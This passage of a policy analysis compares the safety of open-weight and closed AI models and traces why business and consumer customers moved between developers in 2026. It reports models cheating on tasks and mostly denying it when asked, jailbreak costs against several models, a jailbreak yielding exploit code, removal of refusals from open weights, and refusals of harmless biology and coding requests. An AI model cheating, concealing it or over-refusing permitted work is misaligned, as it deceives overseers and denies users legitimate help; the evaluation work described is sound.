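| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

A customer who moved from GPT-6.2 Astra to the best of the four open-weight models would get an agent that cheated about twenty times as often in these scenarios. But a customer who left Grok 4.7 for any of the four would get an agent that cheated less often. A developer's name is also a poor guide to how often a model cheats, because the rates for the two Google models differed by more than 40 percentage points.

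Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model could plausibly be anywhere from nearly as honest as GPT-6.2 Astra to about level with the best Gemini 4 model. The gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

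Even the leading developers' models cheat a good deal under other conditions. In July 2026 AISI examined how five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic behaved during cyber tests. All five sometimes broke the rules, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). For example, they searched the internet for ready-made answers or attacked systems outside the task. They attempted to cheat in between 7.8% of runs, for Claude Mythos Preview, and 14.1%, for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). These models were older than those at the top of Gray Swan's table, and models may cheat more on difficult hacking challenges than on ordinary office work.

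Protections against misuse also vary among closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four closed models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. Ordinary safety benchmarks can make such differences look smaller than they are. *A Safety Report*, a comparison from early 2026, gave average safe rates of 91.59% for GPT-5.2 and 88.06% for Gemini 3 Pro. Those are earlier versions than the ones FAR.AI tested, but a customer who saw a gap of less than four points would hardly expect one company's model to withstand testing when the other's safeguards could be defeated for a few hundred dollars.

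Judging by FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's tests, the weakest closed models protect the public much less than the strongest, and some are worse than open-weight models for honest work. A customer who wants to leave over safety therefore has to compare particular models, because a supplier's decision to keep its weights private is little guide to how its model will behave.

### What a developer cannot do after publishing the weights

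Closed models have one advantage regardless of how well the developer trained them, because it can keep monitoring, correcting or withdrawing them after release. AISI points out that publishing the weights ends this control permanently.

Monitoring is the most general safeguard that open-weight models lose, because it can reveal patterns that a model's own refusals miss. A closed developer can see that one account has sent hundreds of slightly different requests about breaking into the same kind of hospital system, even if no single request looks alarming. Anyone with the weights can also remove the trained refusals, so CAISI treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

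FAR.AI found weaknesses in the defences of models from xAI and Google, but both companies could still strengthen those defences for every user at once. If an open-weight model had had the same weakness, a conscientious company would have installed the corrected version, but a criminal who found the old one more helpful would have kept using it.

This makes the last weeks before release especially important for an open-weight developer. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen the controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Two weeks may be enough to find a serious fault. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after receiving access, and got a revised version a week later.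 But OpenAI could also have made changes after the launch, while Z.ai would have had to find every serious fault before releasing the weights.

The developer of a closed model can change it without customers' agreement, which is a disadvantage for them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracked released models from ten developers between early October and early November 2026, using 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most results were steady, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in a few days. Biologists whose harmless questions had been refused would have welcomed the change. An equally sudden change could weaken a safeguard, and a customer who relied on test results from the launch would not know. A self-hosted model stays the same until its operator changes it, so an evaluation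 of it remains valid until then.

### How far weaker capability offsets weaker safeguards

An open-weight model that never refuses a harmful request is still not very dangerous if it can't carry the request out. Researchers call the relevant quantity marginal risk, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) defines as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already within people's reach.

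OpenAI applied this reasoning before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, on the assumption that someone else would try. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" threshold for biological risk. If even this version fell short of that threshold, the weights could hardly give a criminal much dangerous ability.

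The strength of the argument depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, which let it compare 35 models on one scale even though they had taken different selections of 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that are not public.

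CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall performance was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months old. For cyber tasks alone, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, with five attempts per task. The higher one comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model has to plan and carry out many steps. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says it probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

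The gap appears even smaller on other measures. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on a composite index of economically useful tasks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5. A model can be nearly as good as its closed rivals at ordinary work and still be well behind them at building exploits. That combination is attractive to customers because they want to move their ordinary work.

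Kimi K3 shows how large the remaining difference in dangerous skills could be. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 flaws to exploit. It never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 completed a full attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. Two leading closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

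The closed models achieved these results with their system-level safeguards switched off, and an ordinary user has to get past those safeguards first. Suppose they stop a share b of all attempts at this attack, and the remaining attempts succeed seven times in ten. The closed model is then exactly as useful to an attacker as Kimi K3 when

0.7 × (1 − b) = 0.1

which gives b ≈ 86%. If the safeguards stop fewer attempts than that, the closed model is the more dangerous of the two in spite of them. If they stop more, Kimi K3 is. For exploits that lead to arbitrary code execution, where Kimi K3 had no success at all, the closed model would remain more useful unless its safeguards stopped practically everything.

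This calculation understates the open-weight model's risk in one respect, because it counts single attempts. A closed developer can ban a user after a few suspicious requests, but someone running Kimi K3 privately can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the probability of at least one success in twenty would be 88%. A real company might notice the failed attempts, though. The simulated network had no defenders, and it contained a planted route for the attack.

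The weaker capability of open-weight models doesn't protect against misuse that is already easy. A model doesn't have to be the best to write convincing scam emails, and for that kind of misuse the lack of monitoring matters more than a capability lag of several months. Weaker capability also doesn't help a customer worried about hijacking, whose agent would be both less capable and easier to hijack.

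The protection is also temporary. Once an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, anyone can use the same capabilities without the closed model's safeguards. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A lag of four months instead of eight halves that time. The lag may also grow again. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and AISI says it cannot predict from its measurements whether open-weight developers will repeat them.

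### Published frameworks and test reports

The leading closed developers generally publish more about their safety work than open-weight developers do. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, self-improvement capabilities, safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI's internal use of the models. It also includes a change log. Nearly all published frontier safety frameworks name chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities that trigger further measures, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

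The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Z.ai published coding results, but CAISI found that it had reported nothing on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. US government scrutiny can also be uneven. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly did not cover open-weight ones when The Next Web described it.

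Some open-weight developers do more to assess risk. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses an open-weight model under a published safety framework and draws on outside evaluations. It rates the risk of losing control of the model as "Limited" because people can still audit what the model has done, measure its behaviour before release, and intervene in what it does. The developer can guarantee the measurement, but after release, auditing and intervention depend on whoever is running the model.

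A framework is valuable to customers partly because it gives them something to enforce, but a customer who leaves a closed developer over a skipped test may move to a company that never promised to run it. The missing promise doesn't make the new company's model more dangerous than the old one, but it leaves the customer with less to point to if something goes wrong and makes it harder for other customers to agree on when to leave.

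Outsiders, however, can check an open-weight model without asking permission. SecureBio could test the unreleased versions of GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI provided them. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and had to limit their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Once the weights were published, anyone with enough computing power could run any tests they liked. Anzen Research has published all the logs and settings from its Kimi K3 audit so that others can repeat the work. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

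Privacy is the other clear advantage of open-weight models, but only for customers who self-host, because a hosting provider is also an outside firm that could access their data. The same privacy that protects honest users also prevents anyone from watching for misuse.

| Aspect | Open-weight models compared with closed ones | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing openly malicious requests | Worse in 2025; the best have improved greatly | The developer's training, and whether anyone has removed the refusals |
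| Refusing exploit-building and sensitive biology | Worse than the strictest closed models | Whether a hosting provider adds filters |
| Resisting agent hijacking | Mostly worse; GLM-5.2 withstood public attacks | Whether the agent reads outsiders' messages, and what it is able to do |
| Honest completion of tasks | Worse than the best closed models, better than the worst | Which two models the customer is comparing |
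| Monitoring and bans | Worse; absent when a customer self-hosts and adds none | The hosting provider's practices |
| Correcting or withdrawing a faulty model | Worse | Nothing can recall copies that people have downloaded |
| Ability to cause serious harm | Lower, and so safer, for some months | The capability lag, and how hard the harmful task is |
| Safety frameworks and test reports | Often worse | The developer; some publish both |
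| Privacy | Better with self-hosting, similar with a hosting provider | Who runs the model |
| Protection from unannounced changes | Better with self-hosting | Whether the customer keeps its own copy |
| Outside inspection | Better | Whether evaluators have the skills and computing power |

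## Who leaves closed developers, why, and where do they go?

Most companies that have publicly moved work from closed to open-weight models say they did it to save money. The best-documented departure over ethics, a boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026, mostly benefited another closed model. If these cases are typical, there is little overlap between the customers who leave in protest and those who move to less safe models.

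### How much work has moved to open-weight models

Much of the evidence on open-weight models comes from counting tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) on OpenRouter, an intermediary that connects customers to many AI services. According to Quartz (2026), CNBC reported in July 2026 that US companies sent 4.5% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025. The share was above 30% every week from 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46%. Most popular Chinese models are open-weight, so this share is a reasonable but imperfect guide to open-weight use.

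Other estimates are higher. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 60%. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives 58%, with a brief rise to 63% in the first week of July. The estimates differ, perhaps because the analysts identified US companies or averaged the weeks differently. Tan (2026), in *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*, reports that open models from all countries made up 58% of US use on OpenRouter in August, up from 10% a year earlier.

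Use of US models on OpenRouter can grow even while their share falls, because total use of the platform has grown so fast. A rising share for other models therefore doesn't prove that anyone is leaving. OpenRouter processed 7.18 trillion tokens in one week of November 2025 and 210 trillion in the week ending 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026). In the later week, three US models together processed 19.21 trillion tokens, more than all models had processed in the earlier week.

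OpenRouter is also only a small part of the market. Its figures exclude consumer apps and requests that customers send straight to a developer, buy through a large cloud company or run on their own machines. The investment firm Activant Capital says the platform's users are disproportionately start-ups and estimates that it handles 5–10% of the world's tokens. That may be too high, since Activant also reports that a single hosting provider, Fireworks, was handling about nine times as many. OpenRouter's figures could overstate the move to open weights, because start-ups probably adopt cheap models sooner than banks do. They could also understate it, because OpenRouter doesn't host fine-tuned models, so a bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own use won't appear in them.

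Vercel and Ramp publish data on other parts of the market. Vercel's AI Gateway, like OpenRouter, passes requests to many models. Vercel reports spending as well as tokens in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Ramp, which manages expenses for US businesses, counts how many of its customers pay for each AI service. In *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), it estimates open-weight use from payments to "model-serving platforms", which include hosting providers and intermediaries.

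| Measure of open-weight use in 2026 | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | 11% in April | 36% in July |
| Share of spending on Vercel's gateway | Under 4% in April | 8.6% in July |
| Share of AI-buying firms that pay a model-serving platform (Ramp) | 4.5% in January | 6.4% in August |

For a closed developer worried about a sanction, the spending row matters most. Open-weight tokens on the gateway cost about a seventh as much as tokens from the leading closed developers, so a large shift in work means a much smaller shift in spending. Total spending on the gateway rose 37% in July, so the four largest US developers' combined sales there grew by more than a quarter even though their share of spending fell from 95% to 89%.

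Google's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from 24% to 10.7% in a month when total volume grew by 59%, so it processed about 29% fewer tokens than in June. Most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek, especially in personal assistants. This is good evidence that work can move quickly, at least where customers can switch models by changing one line of code, as they can on this gateway.

Open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7% in December to 56% by August, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports a record daily share of 62% on 22 August but warns against treating one gateway as the whole market.

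Open-weight models can process more than half the tokens on two platforms even though only about 6% of Ramp's AI-buying customers pay for a model-serving platform, because a few firms use far more AI than the rest. In June the median firm using a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying firm. Ramp's measure can overcount users of open-weight models, because these platforms also sell closed models, and can undercount them, because a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may not pay for a platform.

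Open-weight models are still uncommon among large companies. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes them as "far from the norm" outside a few areas, such as heavily regulated industries. PwC's chief AI engineer told Kulp that open-weight models were among clients' top three topics, but he had not seen clients use them at scale. In June 2026, about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production. Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* reports that the research firm Gartner estimates open models handle less than 10% of business uses today and predicts they will handle more than 50% within two years.

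### What customers save

For its simulated network attacks, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2 got about as far through the attack as Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5, so the roughly seventyfold price gap between Opus and V4-Pro exaggerates the saving for equal work. A company with a demanding task could easily spend the difference on repeated attempts or on people to correct the results.

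NIST reported that in 2025 one of the US models in CAISI's tests cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to perform at a similar level on 13 benchmarks. A model with a low price per token can still cost more to use if it needs many more tokens to finish the job. However, the comparison covered DeepSeek V3.1, and the companies that moved in 2026 were choosing among much newer models at different prices.

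Some closed developers sell cheap models too. On Vercel's gateway in July, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost about a sixth of the average price per token, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about a sixteenth. GPT-5-Nano accounted for 85% of the volume that OpenAI added that month. Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost more than two-thirds of the average. As Vercel points out, OpenAI's customers can cut costs without leaving, but Anthropic's have to go elsewhere.

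After a series of price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, the average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens also fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by about September 2026. Such cuts may keep customers who were about to leave over cost, and could keep some who were angry about a lapse, as discounts did in the earlier illustration.

### The companies that moved

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, sells AI assistants that manage email and calendars. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had become Lindy's largest expense, costing more than the salaries of its two dozen or so employees. In June 2026 Lindy's chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced that the company had moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, which he said was ten times cheaper. He described the move to NPR as "a very, very simple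 business decision", though Lindy had its own reasons to care about safety, since an assistant that reads strangers' emails is exposed to agent hijacking.

Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers and has OpenAI as an investor, previously customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that model costs pushed Harvey's gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June, when it was spending $1.50 to provide its service for every dollar of revenue. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3. According to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026), Harvey said its new model outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. If so, Harvey lost no quality in its main kind of work and would have had good reason to switch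 even at equal prices.

Nolan also describes a narrower move by Thomson Reuters, which switched document-review work from Claude to an in-house model developed from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The dating app Tinder has so far moved only some of its ordinary users' requests. In January it expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. 机器之心 reports that Tinder's chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said he didn't want another tenfold increase. He thinks the leading closed models are already capable enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, so Tinder will have little reason to pay extra for them as open-weight models catch up.

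The telecommunications company AT&T is the largest of these cases, processing about 45 billion tokens a day. Open models handled 20% of its AI use in May 2026, about 25% in mid-August and 40% by September. The company aims to reach 70% within a year. Andy Markus, its chief data and AI officer, told Dow Jones that some applications had become 80% to 90% cheaper. Open models now summarise all of AT&T's customer-service call transcripts and help find the causes of network faults.

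AT&T's choice of models shows that a cost-conscious customer can still care about some kinds of risk. Tan reports that the company studies Chinese models but was not using any in September, relying instead on open models from US companies, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Other firms hesitate to use Chinese models because of regulation and privacy. Harman Kaur of the cybersecurity company Tanium told Kulp that Chinese models tend to perform better, but she wasn't sure Tanium should provide them to its customers. These worries are mostly about a company's own data, legal position and reputation, not about harm to strangers.

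Open-weight models also attract customers for reasons other than cost. Markus told Dow Jones that protecting AT&T's data made open models "nonnegotiable", and that using several models kept the company from depending on one supplier. The data-centre company Digital Realty runs an internal chat system on open-weight models so that customer data never reaches an outside developer's closed model. A vice-president at the software company SmartBear told Kulp that he liked avoiding the risk that an AI developer would launch a competing product. Some companies also wanted protection against refusals or a sudden loss of access. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reports complaints that closed developers had not explained how they would protect business customers' intellectual property.

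None of these companies gave a broken safety promise as its reason, but they may not have told reporters everything. A chief executive can please investors by announcing a tenfold saving, but accusing a supplier of carelessness may annoy a company that still provides some of the firm's software. NPR also found that many firms were reluctant to advertise their use of Chinese models, so the known cases may not be typical.

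Some customers have stayed with closed models because mistakes cost them more than tokens do. Jon Gordner runs Comment.io, a start-up building a document editor for programmers and AI agents. He told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his team had to spend two or three weeks fixing its errors. He also benefits from monthly subscriptions that OpenAI and Anthropic sell for much less than the same use would otherwise cost, and he expects to reconsider open-weight models when the discounts end.

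### Why most companies leave only in part

Most of these companies use both closed and open-weight models, with routing software that decides which model handles each request. AT&T's "smart router" picks the most cost-effective model for a task, so a request to summarise a phone call might go to an open-weight model while a difficult programming job goes to Claude. Digital Realty chooses models partly by how sensitive the data is. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, applications with heavy traffic on its gateway use more than 30 models on average.

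With routing, a developer can lose most of a customer's requests but a much smaller share of the revenue from that customer. Suppose a company sends a closed developer 70,000 simple requests a month at 1 cent each and 30,000 hard ones at 5 cents each, paying $2,200 in total. If it moves all the simple requests to an open-weight model, the developer loses 70% of the requests but only 32% of the revenue, and still earns $1,500. If the number of hard requests then grows by half, the company will pay the developer $2,250, slightly more than before.

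The real data fit this pattern. Of the firms that paid for model-serving platforms in June, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Only about one in 500 of Ramp's AI-buying customers used such a platform without paying either developer. In July, Anthropic received 65% of all spending on Vercel's gateway while processing 30% of the tokens, and it received more than 80% of the spending on coding agents. Holmes reports in *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* that AT&T intends only to keep its staff's spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models from rising each year. Uber has kept its AI costs flat since March while its use has grown, partly by running open-weight models on hosting services, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

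Routing makes it easier for a customer to switch models, but it has mixed effects on the customer's power to punish a lapse. Of the thousands of teams that used Vercel's gateway heavily in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. A company with this kind of system could move work away from a developer within days of a lapse, which makes its threat to leave more credible. But the company has often already moved the work that was easiest to move, to cut costs, so it can no longer threaten to withdraw that work. The work that remains with the closed developer tends to be difficult and well paid, with no good substitute available to the company.

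Work moved to an open-weight model may still run under outside supervision. NPR reports that some US users download Chinese models and run them on their own machines, but that many use paid services such as Featherless and OpenRouter, partly to keep their data in the United States. AT&T runs some open models in its own data centres and expects to keep using cloud services too. There is no reliable count of how much work is self-hosted, because companies that run models privately have no reason to report their traffic. The available data therefore don't show how much protection the average departing customer gives up.

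### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT began in January 2026 as a campaign to persuade people to cancel ChatGPT. Its supporters complained, among other things, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political group supporting Donald Trump, as Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports. The campaign became much more prominent at the end of February, after a dispute over military uses of AI.

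The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology within six months, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users posting instructions for deleting ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude. Some accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of opportunism because he had earlier supported Anthropic's position.

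This was not clearly a lapse. Altman said the agreement contained the main limits Anthropic had wanted, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans remain responsible for the use of force. Limits on autonomous weapons are a safety matter, so users who doubted that the Pentagon would respect them had a safety complaint. But much of the anger was about Trump, the military and OpenAI's timing, and much less of it was about skipped tests, weak safeguards against criminals or the risk of losing control of AI.

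Estimates of the boycott's size vary widely depending on the measure. The organisers claimed 2.5 million signatures. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, compares this with app data showing that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% after the Pentagon deal, while downloads fell 13%. One-star reviews rose 775% in one day. These percentages compare a few bad days with normal ones and don't measure how many people left. Signing a petition or deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and most of the people leaving had never paid for one.

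ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so even if every signatory had left for good, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.3% of them. Alberto also considers a deliberately extreme case in which 10 million people leave, 5% of whom had been paying about $20 a month. OpenAI would then lose $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026. A loss that small would not deter a company from signing a contract worth up to $200 million that might lead to others, although bad publicity could also make it harder to recruit staff or win business customers.

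Claude benefited immediately, becoming the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on Saturday 28 February and pushing ChatGPT into second place. Its downloads quadrupled in ten days, according to Alberto, and Anthropic reported record sign-ups every day for a week. Anthropic also made it easier to leave ChatGPT by releasing a tool that imported a user's saved memories from another chatbot, according to *OpenAI Lobbied for Anthropic at the Pentagon, Then Took the Deal*.

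The boycott doesn't explain all of this growth. Claude had climbed from 42nd place in the App Store into the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and it had stayed there since. The president's attack on Anthropic also publicized Claude to people who may never have used ChatGPT or heard of QuitGPT. Claude's first place in the download chart doesn't show how many of its new users had left a competitor.

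OpenAI first defended the agreement. Altman argued that the company could still decide what system to build and could include protections against crossing its limits. He had described those limits when he announced the deal, so they were not a concession to the boycotters. The first few days of protest did not make OpenAI give up its Pentagon work, if that was the aim.

It is harder to tell how long the effect lasted. Alberto reports that ChatGPT's share of US mobile use among AI chatbots was already falling well before the boycott, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok grew. A further fall after February could be part of that trend, and the spike in uninstalls doesn't show how many people later reinstalled the app.

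The data on businesses are better, but they don't isolate the effect of the boycott either. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April the share of Ramp's business customers paying OpenAI fell by 2.9 points to 32.3%, while Anthropic's rose by 3.8 points to 34.4%. Some companies may have switched in protest, but Anthropic had also been winning businesses with new products. Ramp put OpenAI's share at 39.5% by June and 39.8% by August. Such a large rise so soon after April may partly reflect a revision to Ramp's data. Either way, there was no sign by the summer that OpenAI had suffered a lasting loss of business customers.

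### After the safety resignations and dismissals of autumn 2026

The next controversy was much more about technical safety. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

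It is unclear whether any customers left either developer because of these events. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026), found that business spending on AI reached a new peak in October, 1.65% above September's. But this total covers all AI services together, so it can't show whether customers moved from one developer to another, let alone why.

We can't answer the question from OpenAI's revenue either. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. The lack of growth isn't good evidence of a boycott, because prices had been falling since March and businesses were telling Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for their staff. Average AI spending by the top 1% of Ramp's customers had already dropped 9.7% in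 August, before the resignations and dismissals, though summer holidays may have contributed. QuitGPT is an even less likely cause, because OpenAI's annualised revenue more than doubled in the year of that boycott, from a little over $20 billion in late 2025.

Customers worried by the autumn's events also had a harder choice than those who quit ChatGPT in March. Anthropic was an obvious alternative then because it had just accepted a heavy penalty for refusing to change its position. A customer who believed Coxon's criticism of both companies would have had no reason to expect better from switching between them.

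### Why the two groups went to different places

Individuals leaving ChatGPT needed another easy-to-use app. Claude was a close substitute, but an open-weight model accessed through an API would have been a poor one for most of them. Rutger Bregman, a historian who promoted QuitGPT, argued that successful boycotts offer people good alternatives. This fits the earlier illustration, in which a lapse drives away far more customers if a closed rival sells a nearly identical product. Companies such as Lindy and Tinder, by contrast, already had engineers connecting AI models to their own software, so a cheaper open-weight model was a realistic choice for them.

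The timing also suggests two separate movements. Chinese models' share of US companies' OpenRouter tokens had been above 30% since early February, nearly three weeks before the Pentagon deal, so the deal can't have caused that increase. The Chinese company MiniMax made the most-used model on OpenRouter in the same month that Claude rose to the top of the App Store.

Customers who switch to a closed rival for a new feature or a different political tone may also end up with a less safe chatbot. Grok's share of US mobile use rose from 1.6% to 15.2% during 2025, while ChatGPT's fell, but later Grok models did badly in tests of both cheating and safeguards against misuse.

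Many businesses can also protest without finding a new supplier. In early 2026, 16% of Ramp's business customers were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic, double the share a year earlier (Kharazian, 2026). If one developer had a lapse, these customers could move work to the other. As long as they kept paying both, Ramp's count of paying firms would not change, even if one developer lost most of their business.

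There is no known case of a company leaving a closed developer because of a lapse and moving to a less safe open-weight model. Lindy, Harvey, Tinder, Thomson Reuters and AT&T all moved work to open-weight models, but for other reasons. QuitGPT supporters left for ethical reasons, but mostly moved to Claude. There may be unreported cases, since token counts and payment records don't include motives and a firm may prefer to leave quietly. Such cases may also be rare because, until the autumn of 2026, customers with ethical objections to one leading closed developer could usually find another they trusted more.

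## Do safeguards and access bans push customers towards open-weight models?

Some customers have moved work to open-weight models for reasons related to safety, but not because of a safety lapse. They found a closed model's safeguards too strict or lost access to the model altogether. If customers leave more readily over strict safeguards than over broken promises, the availability of open-weight models could mean that a closed developer loses more business by being cautious than by being careless. Most of the evidence comes from two events in the summer of 2026.

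### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

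Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order cited national security authorities but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, attackers could already get anything the suspension withheld by downloading an open-weight model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but it also reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

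The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

### What Fable 5's users did next

For users who lost access to Fable 5, the easiest alternative was another Claude model. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes a script that sent the model a request about once a minute until access ended at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The error message included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8. Users could also have switched to a closed rival such as GPT-5.5, or to an open-weight model.

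Within four days of the suspension, many people in the industry were predicting that it would do damage. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a blunt restriction could "push workarounds into less transparent channels".

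*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) measured how many tokens customers sent to each developer's models on OpenRouter. Fable 5 was available for most of the first four days of the second week in this table, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic's share | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
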